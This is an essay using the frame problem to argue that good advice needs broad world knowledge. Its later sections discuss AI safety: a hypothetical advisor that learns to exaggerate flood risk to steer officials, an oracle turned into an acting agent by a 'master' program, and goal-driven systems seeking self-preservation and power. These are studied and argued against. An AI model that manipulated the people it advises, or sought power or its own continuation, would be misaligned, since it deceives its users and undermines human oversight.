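# The frame problem as an argument that good advice needs open-ended world knowledge

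## The frame problem, from logic to relevance

The frame problem began in artificial intelligence as the question of how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, named it in 1969. From the late 1970s, philosophers of mind used the same name for the much wider question of how any reasoner finds what is relevant to its situation without examining everything it knows.

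The wider puzzle supports an argument that good advice requires a general world model, meaning knowledge of how things in many domains affect one another. According to this argument, nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a serious decision, so an advisor needs such a model to reliably point out what does matter. Logicians have largely solved the original problem, but the argument depends only on the wider one, which is still open.

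### The problem in logic

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove something trivial, that a person can get into conversation with a friend by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. They worked in the situation calculus, a notation that treats the world as a series of situations, each the result of an action in the one before. Their axioms were not enough for the proof because they allowed the caller's telephone to vanish while he consulted the book, so they had to add a separate assumption that he still has it afterwards.

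The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example of what goes wrong, using two rules. One is that an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour, and the other is that an object is in a given place after someone moves it there.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its location follows from the rules. By the painting rule, A is blue immediately after it is painted, and by the moving rule, it is in the garden after the move. Neither rule specifies an object's colour after a move. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every world that satisfies the premises, and a world in which moving objects outdoors turns them green satisfies both rules.

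The obvious repair is to add the missing statements, which McCarthy called frame axioms. For example, if x had colour c before a move, x has colour c after it; if x was at p before someone painted it, x is at p afterwards. These axioms work, but almost every pairing of an action with a property needs one, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. With M actions and N properties, the total is close to M × N. A small domain of 100 actions and 50 properties has 5,000 pairings, and if each action changes exactly one property, 4,900 of them need a frame axiom. Each additional property requires about 100 more.

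No blanket axiom can replace the individual frame axioms. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects "if anything is blue, it stays blue" because it is false in any domain where someone can paint a blue thing red. Brute force did work in toy settings. An early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, could go through all its frame axioms because its surroundings were so bare.

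People instead assume by default that a thing stays as it was unless there is reason to think something changed it. Specialists call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express such a default, which must give way to new information, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion that already followed. Suppose we have a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, and someone moves A into a pot of paint. A sensible reasoner withdraws the conclusion that A kept its colour. In classical logic the conclusion stands, and the new fact contradicts it. We could add an exception for the paint pot, but the rule would also need exceptions for leaving A in strong sunlight, dragging it through mud, and endless other cases.

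Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes roughly that exceptions are as few as the known facts allow. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) agreed with the AI researcher Drew McDermott that formalizing non-monotonic reasoning essentially solved the frame problem.

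That was premature, as McDermott himself showed two years later when he and Steve Hanks published the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A naive default rule allows the expected ending, in which the victim dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives, because each ending requires one exception to the assumption that things stay as they were. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect consequences. Several solutions now exist that are good enough for logic-based AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

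The default depends on which properties one counts. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, invented a property to show this. He called a particle a "fridgeon" at any moment when his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator on then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. Nobody wants to keep track of fridgeons, but logic gives no reason to leave them out, since it can represent them compactly. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, answer that nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, whereas it follows from food's being in a refrigerator that the food will keep longer. Their answer seems right, and it already appeals to what is worth knowing.

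### Robots, a bomb and Hamlet

Dennett introduces the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery sits on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but fails to work out that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

Its designers build R1D1, which deduces both the intended effects and the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring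 thousands of implications, and the bomb goes off again.

R2D1's failure is the instructive one because the robot must derive and examine an implication before it can label it irrelevant, so the labelling adds to the work it was supposed to save. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, on why extra axioms about relevance do not help a deductive system. Axioms only permit conclusions, so a system with relevance axioms still produces all the unwanted theorems, plus more theorems about how irrelevant they are.

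Better knowledge would not have saved the robots either. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for everything its actions might bring about. It believes with probability 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. It still has to find the belief it needs, the one about the bomb, among all the others. Dennett's image for this is a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff despite its knowledge of cliffs and gravity. McCarthy objected that an encyclopedia has no mechanism for using its facts and could not walk at all, but his correction rather strengthens the point. An advisor could know every fact that bears on a decision and still fail to mention the most important one.

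Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The Stanford entry illustrates it with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. The robot must update its record of where the cup is. The room temperature and the teapot's position have not changed, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could keep checking facts indefinitely, so it needs a way to decide when to assume that everything else is unchanged. A rule to stop after checking everything relevant would not help, because the robot would still have to work out what is relevant, and that varies with the task. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Fodor doubted that any boundary fixed beforehand would be safe, because any piece of knowledge may turn out to bear on any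 other when we form beliefs, a property he called isotropy.

Sperber and Wilson think that Fodor set the standard absurdly high, because nobody ever uses all the relevant evidence they have. If you cook osso buco for your grandmother because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it, your choice is reasonable even if you forget that she once complained that good veal is impossible to find. On their account, a mind weighs effort against benefit. It starts with whatever comes to mind most easily, then puts more effort into productive lines of thought and drops the others, while other thoughts compete for the same resources. They admit that such a mind will abandon some promising lines too soon.

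This is a persuasive explanation of how people ever get round to acting. It is less reassuring to someone with a great deal at stake, because a good advisor would have brought up the remark about veal. Fodor answered such appeals with a related point, that human limits may justify having a cut-off but do not determine where it should fall.

### Which question matters for advice

The one name by now covers three questions. The technical frame problem is about representation, and default reasoning answers it.

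A separate question is how a program can compute the effects of an action without processing every fact that the action left unchanged. Most symbolic AI programs use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates the entries for whatever has changed and leaves the rest as they were. This takes little computation, but someone must already have decided what counts as a likely change. A robot following this strategy updates the cup and the cupboard but never checks the spoon, because its goal did not involve spoons.

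Most philosophers now use "the frame problem" to mean the relevance problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. Web search shows how this differs from the question of how much computation reasoning takes. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. We therefore understand how a system can quickly access an enormous store of information, but not how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

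Advice turns on the relevance problem. A small calculation by the computer scientist Ronald Loui shows why. Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, imagines choosing between an Alfa Romeo and an economy car at a rental desk. The economy car is worth 2 units of utility to him. There is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and at −1 if it does not:

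0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4

So he should rent the Alfa. Then he thinks of how his department chairman will react, and the two values fall to 8 and −4:

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8

The economy car is now the best option. The arithmetic was correct both times, and a neater logic or a faster computer would not have changed the first answer. Adding the chairman's reaction changed it. That reaction is a consideration, meaning a fact or possibility that might bear on the decision. It is also decision-relevant, meaning that taking it into account changes which option is best.

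In discussions of decisions, "frame" usually means the set of options, factors and outcomes that a reasoner considers. Loui's first frame left out the chairman. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, fell back on an ideal in which a model already implicitly includes whatever it leaves out, so spelling out those details cannot change the choice. Loui accepts as unavoidable that spelling them out sometimes reverses the choice.

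### The quarrel over the name

Several AI researchers have complained that the philosophers' problem is not the frame problem. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In a 1985 note, McCarthy proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem and inventing a more descriptive one for the general problem. Dennett anticipated this complaint. He apologises to both men for taking over their term, and borrows Hayes's phrase "the whole pudding" for the larger problem.

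Loui also thinks that people have confused the frame problem with other puzzles. He keeps the name "Hamlet's problem" for the question of when to stop deliberating, and calls the question of how to know which stones to leave unturned without turning them "the problem of turning stones". He responds to both by giving up on optimality. Deliberation starts from a small model of the decision and enlarges it for as long as time allows, and he accepts that the model will leave out many relevant considerations.

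*Framing the Frame Problem* (Lormand 1991) makes the most careful case for separating the technical frame problem from the relevance problem. It describes a computer whose only goal is to report as many effects of an event as it can. No effect is irrelevant to that goal, so the computer has no relevance problem, but it still needs a way to infer that unaffected facts persist without storing an axiom for each of them. Lormand concludes that the technical frame problem cannot be a special case of the relevance problem, and he would rather call it the persistence problem. He seems to be right, so the success of non-monotonic logic is no evidence either way about how hard it is to find what is relevant.

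None of this damages the argument about advice, which depends on a premise about relevance rather than axioms. Lormand calls the terminological issue unimportant and grants that smart robots will have to solve the relevance problem, but he denies that the problem is deep. A robot could search backwards from its goal of keeping the battery away from the bomb, then check only what its plan implies for batteries and bombs when a wagon rolls. It could also rank its rules of inference by reliability, likelihood of applying and usual usefulness, and try the best ones first.

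Yet Lormand sees that the ranking can be wrong. If squeaking wheels trigger the bomb, the number of times the wheels turn matters after all, and the colour of the walls matters if the paint camouflages the door. To get the rankings right, he says, different people must find out how often wagons malfunction and how often people put bombs on them. He concludes that a well-informed computer must incorporate the findings of experts in "wildly diverse domains". He means to replace the philosophers' profound puzzle with a great deal of ordinary science, but in doing so he concedes most of the argument about advice. Even if finding what is relevant is routine search, the search works only for a system that already knows a lot about many different parts of the world, although Lormand would expect people to collect that knowledge one domain at a time.

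## The argument, premise by premise

The argument about advice extends Lormand's point about wagons and bombs to decisions in general, in five steps:

1. The best option in a decision can turn on facts from any domain.
2. No list that people draw up beforehand contains all of these facts.
3. An advisor that reliably flags what matters must therefore notice such facts case by case.
4. Only broad knowledge of how things affect one another allows it to do that.
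5. Such an advisor therefore needs a general world model.

Steps 1 and 2 support step 3, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. The conclusion is that the advisor needs a general world model, but it leaves open whether having one is enough.

Nobody seems to have published all five steps together, so this version is a reconstruction. The first two steps come from philosophical work on the relevance problem. Something close to the last two came up in an AI safety dispute over whether a machine that only gives advice would be less dangerous than one that acts.

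### The tool AI exchange

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

Karnofsky modeled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well.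 If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting some, and people decide whether to. Karnofsky thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match people at every kind of intellectual work, could run as a tool and would be far safer that way.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed the idea by email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, defended the institute's work, and Karnofsky sketched a program for him. The program first infers what the user wants from the user's request. It then uses the data to predict the outcome of each possible action, scores it, and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky stipulated that the data and the set of possible actions were fixed. He thought only the prediction function would have to do anything beyond the abilities of current people and computers.

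The loop over every possible action assumes away much of the relevance problem. A plan with just 40 yes-or-no choices has more than a trillion versions, and the program still has to get those choices from somewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, raised a version of this difficulty in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, pointing out that even Google Maps does not check every route. Route planners search selectively, and some of the faster methods don't guarantee the best route. A general planner would have to be far more selective, so its recommendation would depend partly on which plans its search could easily generate.

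Karnofsky's critique also quotes an earlier essay, in which Yudkowsky said that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn and pick its answers from all possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague. He replied that existing software already searches and optimizes in tool mode, and he saw no reason why more powerful software could not do the same.

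Tallinn's emails come closest to steps 4 and 5. He asked whether the Google Maps AGI would need a complete "oracle" inside it, a system that can answer questions in general. If an oracle could answer some questions that the tool could not, he reasoned, the tool would make poor predictions in any domain that involved those questions. He later applied this to people, arguing that a tool that is worse than humans at some activity cannot predict what individual humans will do when they engage in it. So ignorance of one domain leads to poor predictions in others, because what happens in one affects the rest.

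Karnofsky hardly contested this. He wrote that he had been thinking of his tool as a form of oracle all along. But he doubted that greater intelligence would make people predictable, since we are much smarter than insects and still cannot predict a given insect's behavior with much precision. This is a fair point about the limits of broad knowledge, but it does not favor an advisor with narrow knowledge.

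The two men therefore agreed on something like step 5 but disagreed about how dangerous the result would be. Neither argued that considerations cannot be listed in advance, and neither said what makes a consideration matter to a decision.

### How much a consideration is worth

Decision theory has a standard answer to that last question. The value of information about X is the expected utility of choosing after learning X, minus the expected utility of choosing now:

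V(X) = E[max_a E(U | a, X)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a stands for an option and U for utility. The second term is the expected utility of the option that looks best now. To get the first term, we find the expected utility of the best option given each possible answer to X, then average these values, weighting each by the probability of that answer. V(X) is positive, and X is decision-relevant, if at least one possible answer would make a different option better. Otherwise V(X) is zero.

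On this definition, a fact can raise costs a lot and still have no bearing on the choice. If the price of steel adds 10 million to every way of repairing a bridge, the repair will go over budget, but nobody has a reason to switch methods.

In an invented example, with all costs in millions, a road authority has to repair a bridge. Closing the bridge fully costs 4, and closing half of it costs 5. Full closure sends all the traffic onto a riverside detour that has a 0.2 chance of flooding during the work. A flood adds 20 to the cost of full closure and nothing to the cost of half closure.

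| Option | Detour stays dry (0.8) | Detour floods (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close fully | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Close half | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An advisor that models floods recommends half closure. It can also calculate what the authority should pay for a forecast that is certain to be right. If the forecast is for a flood, the authority will close half the bridge, at a cost of 5. If it is for dry weather, the authority will close the bridge fully, at a cost of 4. The expected cost with the forecast is

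0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2

and the forecast is worth 5 − 4.2 = 0.8.

An advisor that does not model floods puts the expected cost of full closure at 4 and the alternative at 5, so it recommends full closure. The actual expected cost of full closure is 8, so the authority loses 3 in expectation. The advisor cannot detect this error from its own calculation, because it has no variable for flooding and so no probabilities to put into the formula. If offered the flood forecast, it would value the forecast at zero.

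The 0.8 is the value of certainty to someone who already has floods in mind, while the 3 is the value of being reminded that detours can flood. Only someone with the wider frame can calculate the 3. The formula therefore defines decision-relevance exactly but doesn't help anyone find decision-relevant considerations, because it applies only to those already in the frame.

A general allowance for surprises does not fix this. If the authority adds a 0.2 chance of an unforeseen extra cost of 20 to both options, the expected costs rise to 8 and 9, and full closure still looks better. The allowance changes the ranking only if it is larger for full closure, and the authority would need some idea of what can happen when a bridge closes to know that it should be larger.

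Experienced engineers might have such an idea as a rule of thumb, for example that keeping a road partly open makes surprises easier to handle. The rule gives the right answer here even if nobody thinks of floods, so it counts against the word "only" in step 4. But it is crude, because it would needlessly cost the authority an extra million on every bridge whose detour cannot flood.

Experience corrects the narrow advisor slowly. Four times out of five the detour stays dry, and full closure costs a million less than what the better advisor recommends. If floods on different repairs are independent, the chance of three repairs in a row without a flood is 0.8³, or about 0.51. An authority that compared the two advisors after three repairs would be slightly more likely than not to prefer the wrong one.

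A useful advisor needs to know that detours sometimes flood, roughly how often they do, and roughly how much damage a flood would cause. Full closure has an expected cost of 4 + 20p, where p is the chance of a flood, so it remains the better option as long as p is below 0.05. At p = 0.03, a perfectly reliable forecast would still reduce the expected cost by 0.57, because a flood warning would change the plan. Without a forecast at that probability, an advisor that ignores floods makes the same recommendation as one that models them.

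That damage may depend on facts from yet another area. Suppose most of the 20 million is the cost of cutting off a town from its only hospital. If a second hospital opens on the town's side of the river, the flood matters much less, and full closure may be the better plan. Step 1 is about cases like this, where news about a hospital changes the best way to repair a bridge. An advisor could have separate facts about rivers and hospitals and still miss the connection.

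### "No list" and "reliably"

Step 2 is ambiguous. It may mean that no single list covers all decisions, so that whatever list we write, some decision will depend on a fact missing from it. Or it may mean that no list covers the authority's decision about its bridge, so that whatever the authority writes down, it will leave out something relevant. The second reading is much stronger. If there is even one decision that no list covers, then no list covers all decisions, but the reverse does not follow.

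The weak claim, that no list covers everything from bridge repairs to marriage proposals, is easy to accept. It rules out only a fixed-scope advisor for every kind of decision. A software company can accept it and still sell an advisor for bridge repairs that has floods on its list.

The strong claim would rule out the bridge advisor too, but taken literally it is often false. After the event, people can often name the few facts that would have changed their choice. In the simple version of the bridge example there is only one such fact, so a list with that one item is complete. But the authority cannot tell beforehand which list is complete. The argument therefore needs an intermediate claim, that for decisions of a given kind, nobody can be confident in advance that a list includes everything that will matter. Fodor's isotropy is the usual reason for believing this.

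We could make a list complete by making it vague, but an advisor would still need broad knowledge to use it. For example, "anything that might block the detour" covers floods, landslides and street parades without naming them. The advisor then has to work out what might block this particular detour, which requires the knowledge that the list was meant to replace.

"Reliably" in step 3 means little until we specify how often the advisor misses something relevant to the decision and how often it raises a false alarm. The miss rate alone is not enough, because an advisor that flags every consideration it can think of will have very few misses but be about as useful as R2D1. We also have to compare the harm done by each kind of error.

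Suppose a fixed-scope bridge advisor has one miss per 100 repairs, and each miss costs 3 million on average. Its misses cost an average of 30,000 per repair. A second advisor, with much broader knowledge, has half as many misses and so saves 15,000 per repair. If engineers spend more than 15,000 per repair checking its additional false alarms, the authority should keep the fixed-scope advisor. If each miss costs 3 billion instead, the broader advisor saves 15 million per repair, and the authority could tolerate many more false alarms.

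Whether step 3 is true therefore depends on the miss rate we will accept. For routine decisions, a list may well be good enough. The argument is strongest when a decision is unusual and mistakes are very serious, but such decisions also have the fewest past cases, so it is hard to measure anyone's miss rate on them.

Another objection to the word "only" in step 4, besides rules of thumb, is that an advisor with narrow knowledge could do well if a colleague mentions the flood, or if separate specialist programs cover rivers, traffic and hospitals. These arrangements may work, but they still require broad knowledge somewhere, because someone or something has to recognise that a bridge repair is a matter for the river specialist.

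The knowledge need not be deep, however. To recommend half closure, an advisor has to know that the detour runs beside a river, that rivers flood, and that a flooded detour is a serious problem when the bridge is shut, but it does not have to simulate the river. Step 5 is best read as requiring broad knowledge, with enough detail for the advisor to see when it should ask for a proper forecast.

### Would such an advisor be safe?

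The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Human-centred designs are meant to avoid it by letting people make all the decisions and using the machine only for advice. Some conclude that if good advice requires a general world model, these designs still have the problem.

Tallinn put this to Karnofsky as a dilemma. Either the Google Maps AGI is a narrow system, safe only because it is well below human level in some crucial respect, or it is "an oracle in disguise" that looks safe because we imagine it working in a narrow domain. The argument about advice counts against the first option, since a system with a serious gap in its knowledge will miss things. Tallinn thought the second was risky because anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries it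 out. His example was a program that asks which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky accepted that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to take control of the world than about anyone attaching it to a runaway program. He thought research on making machines friendly would hardly affect that danger, because greedy users would ignore the research and well-meaning users who accepted checks on their power would be safe without it.

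Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, because it applies even when the users mean well. A general world model includes the person who asks for advice. A designer who tries to make even a harmless-sounding instruction such as "explain the consequences to the user" precise ends up with a program that predicts how different explanations will change the user's beliefs and chooses among them on that basis. Which explanation it chooses depends on its objective. Suppose the road authority's engineers train their advisor to minimize the final cost of repairs, and it models how officials react to reports. An honest report of a 0.2 chance of flooding might leave some officials in favour of full closure. A report that exaggerates the chance to 0.6 would make half closure more likely and lower the expected cost, so training would favour the exaggeration.

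This seems to me the best reason for thinking that advisors inherit the problem.

A difficulty much like the one in step 2, but about goals instead of facts, strengthens the argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that it appears impossible to state formally how right behaviour differs from wrong without enumerating every possible case, and they compare the task to writing laws without loopholes. An advisor that flags what matters needs some measure of what matters to people, and nobody can write out a complete one. Even the figure of 20 million for a flood depends on the price someone has put on a delayed ambulance.

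Drexler (2019), by contrast, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that a system with very broad knowledge need not have broad goals and can still perform a bounded task. His example is machine translation. To translate any text as well as a skilled human, a system would need to understand human motivations, cultural references, sport, technical subjects and much else. Engineers therefore train translation systems on huge and varied collections of text, and Drexler expects them to build in more and more knowledge of the world. Yet the system still only turns one string of text into another. Its training rewards only good translations, and no one has to define translation formally to keep it to the task.

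Drexler adds that broad knowledge can make AI systems safer. A system that has learned from news, history, fiction, law and philosophy could predict which actions people would approve of, and other systems could use its predictions as common-sense limits on their plans. A narrow system has no comparable way to recognise that a cheap plan would outrage everyone it affects.

The translation example shows that a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. Whether advice resembles translation is less clear. A bilingual reader can check a translation against the original text, which largely determines what counts as a good one. Advice about a bridge has no comparable standard, and it works by changing what people do. Drexler himself calls it an open question how many tasks are like translation. He also grants that approval may be easy enough to model for self-driving cars but intractable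 for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the classic problems of alignment return. Advice on consequential decisions often has such effects.

Drexler does have an answer to the exaggerated flood report. Designers can score each recommendation by the results expected if the client follows it, ignoring how likely the client is to do so. Exaggerating to persuade the officials then no longer improves the score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that sells advice wants customers to come back, even if its engineers know how to score recommendations this way.

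Bengio and colleagues propose building the general world model without giving it goals. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. They want to train the system to explain what it observes, whereas current systems learn to imitate or please people. Their main reason is that the catastrophic risks come from combining great ability with the pursuit of goals, since almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain power, and a system that only estimates probabilities would have no such reason.

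They also describe ways to keep the system from acquiring goals. The training objective would not depend on the system's interactions with the real world, and its single best solution would be the correct probabilities. More computing power should therefore make the system more accurate, and there would be no equally good solution with a hidden aim. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, as when a prediction about an election influences the vote, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

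Such a system could in principle do what step 3 requires. The road authority might ask how likely it is that full closure will cost more than 10 million. The system would answer 0.2 and, if asked why, would cite the flood, although nobody at the authority had mentioned floods. But Scientist AI is a research plan, and a real version with finite data and computing power would only approximate the correct probabilities. The authority would also have to ask about the right outcomes. A question about cost would not reveal a danger to people living beside the detour unless someone had counted that danger as part of the cost.

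If the plan works, it will answer Yudkowsky's objection better than it answers Tallinn's. A system without goals has no reason to manipulate the officials who consult it, but someone could still connect it to a master program. Bengio and colleagues intend almost the opposite use, with Scientist AI estimating the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk is too high. But they also expect that some operators may deliberately release dangerous systems, and those operators would have no reason to install this guardrail.

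Step 5 implies that a designer who wants an advisor with very few misses cannot restrict its knowledge to one domain. Bengio and colleagues list that restriction among several ways to make an AI system less dangerous. The designer has to rely on the others, such as limiting the actions open to the system, shortening the period over which it can plan, and having a trustworthy system check what it proposes to do. Step 5 does not show by itself that advisors inherit the alignment problem, because it concerns what a system has to know, not what it pursues.

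## Why relevant considerations cannot be listed in advance

The argument depends on the intermediate form of step 2, which is that for a given kind of decision, nobody can be confident in advance that a list contains everything that will matter. Logicians, philosophers and economists have given reasons of varying strength for believing this. One of these reasons counts against every advisor, including those with very broad knowledge.

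### Leaks and bridges

*Circumscription* (1980) describes a difficulty McCarthy met as soon as he tried to write down common-sense knowledge for a program. The program needs a rule about when a rowboat will get someone across a river before it can conclude that it should row across. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many such conditions the rule contains, anyone can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

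His main example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Cannibals who outnumber the missionaries on either bank will eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel reduced the puzzle to three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The numbers begin at 331 and must end at 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible combinations, and eleven crossings are enough to get everyone over.

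McCarthy then imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If we exclude bridges, the person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When we give up and tell them the solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

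Amarel's three numbers cannot represent the bridge, which is a missing option, or the leak, which is a missing fact about an option already under consideration. An advisor that used them could search all 32 combinations and still never recommend the bridge. We could add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considers this cheating, because people understand the puzzle without these additions.

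John McCarthy's remedy is circumscription. The program has a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and if its facts don't imply a leak, it assumes there is none. It can therefore act without a list of every possible obstacle, which is a good reply to the claim that an incomplete list makes action impossible.

But McCarthy adds that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, convention guarantees that it has. If six real travellers brought us the same problem on a river bank, he says, we would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. A good advisor would presumably ask about facts the travellers hadn't mentioned, such as whether there was a bridge.

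McCarthy also does not think that probabilities can replace this kind of reasoning. People settle on the normal interpretation, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they think of these possibilities, and so before they could assign them probabilities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott replies to such worries by saying that people miss things too. Beginners at chess often fail to foresee the result of a move although they have all the information they need. This is a reasonable defence of AI programs, which don't have to be infallible to be as good as people. It doesn't justify relying on a list of considerations, because the people who write the list are equally fallible. Chess is also an easy case, because its rules specify every piece in advance.

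The qualification problem means that no list of conditions for success is ever complete, but the missing conditions may not matter much. Most of what McCarthy's awkward puzzle-solver suggests is far-fetched, and warning every traveller about sea monsters would be unhelpful. A short list of leaks, oars, bridges and bad weather might cover nearly everything that people actually encounter when crossing rivers.

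### Any fact may bear on any other

Fodor's isotropy is a more general claim, because it applies to beliefs about anything. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow 2013) gives an example. The result of tonight's football match is evidence about whether there is beer in your friend's fridge if his favourite team was playing and he usually drinks too much when it wins. Without that background, the two facts seem unrelated. Any two facts could be connected in this way, given the right background beliefs, so we cannot dismiss a pair as unrelated without looking at those beliefs.

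Fodor's model for this was science, where no rule set in advance limits what may count for or against a theory. Chow's example is Newton's discovery that the motions of objects on Earth are relevant to the motions of the planets. They had always been relevant, but an earlier astronomer who tried to list everything relevant to the planets would have left out falling stones. More care would not have helped, because he would first have had to make Newton's discovery.

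Even a complete list of facts would not show how they combine. Drawing the conclusion about the beer takes three beliefs: who won, which team the friend supports, and how he celebrates. A person with only 1,000 beliefs has about 166 million sets of three, nearly all of them useless. Values don't always add up, either. In Loui's example, smoking contributes −20 to the utility of a situation and cancer −50, but the two together contribute −60, not −70, so someone has to state that exception separately.

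Fodor contrasted this kind of reasoning with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after we have measured them, because the visual system cannot use what we have learned. Fodor called such systems informationally encapsulated because they can draw on only a small store of information. Searching a small store for what is relevant is easy. A fixed-scope advisor is encapsulated much like these systems, so it can be fast, but it cannot use facts outside its store to correct its mistakes.

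Isotropy concerns only what could be relevant given some set of background beliefs. Chow notes that an itch on your left hand can bear on whether you will get a promotion, but only if you hold certain superstitions. A sensible person's actual beliefs connect far fewer things. Chow also mentions that Jupiter's position may be relevant to how you should move your hand to pick up a glass of beer, but any such effect is far too small to change what anyone should do. Countless considerations may each bear very slightly on a choice, and an advisor can safely ignore almost all of them.

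People also ignore most possible considerations. Sperber and Wilson think we start with whatever comes to mind most easily, and that this works better than starting at random because evolution and learning have shaped what we notice. We pay more attention to sudden noises than to constant ones, and to our own children than to other people's. Seeing a snake brings back what we know about snakes. Memory also tends to store together things that are likely to be useful together. The mind therefore doesn't need to know in advance what is relevant, as long as its expectations are right often enough.

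This is plausible for everyday life. But the expectations come from past experience, so they should be least reliable for decisions unlike any the person has faced before, and the argument about advice is strongest for those decisions. Sperber and Wilson accept something similar about science. They think an individual working alone has no chance of making a true scientific discovery, and that science comes closer to Fodor's standard only because many people share what they know.

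They also ask why, if rationality requires us to use all the relevant evidence in our memories, it should not require us to use the evidence in libraries and other people's memories. They mean this as a reason to reject Fodor's standard, but people consult advisors because other people and libraries contain evidence they lack.

### Recognising the context

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought that writing a separate list of relevant considerations for each kind of situation would not solve the problem, because choosing the right list would also require judging what is relevant.

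A household robot with one list of considerations for dinner parties and another for ordinary meals has to recognise which kind of meal it is serving before it can use either list. Six people at the table might be guests, a large family or a residents' committee. The good wine glasses suggest a dinner party, but the robot has to know that glasses are worth noticing and what they mean in this house, where the family may use them every Sunday. It needs a wider context to interpret the glasses, and a still wider one to recognise that context. Dreyfus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that the AI worker faces "a regress of contexts". Critics of classical AI add that its successes came in chess and other narrow domains, where the set of possibly relevant facts was fixed and known beforehand.

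The regress depends on the assumption that a system can recognise a context only by features it has already picked out as relevant in some broader context. But Chow suggests that a few simple cues might identify the situation directly, without judging the wider context. The robot could treat any table with wine glasses and more than four plates as a dinner party, and it would usually be right.

Fodor described a similar regress in the choice of methods. To choose a rule of thumb, we need a method for choosing it, then a method for choosing that method, and so on. Chow replies that features of the problem may trigger the rule, or that the rule may be built into the mind, in which case nobody chooses it. Loui stops the regress similarly for computer programs, whose designers find out beforehand which search strategies work well. The program uses those strategies without first proving that they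 suit the case.

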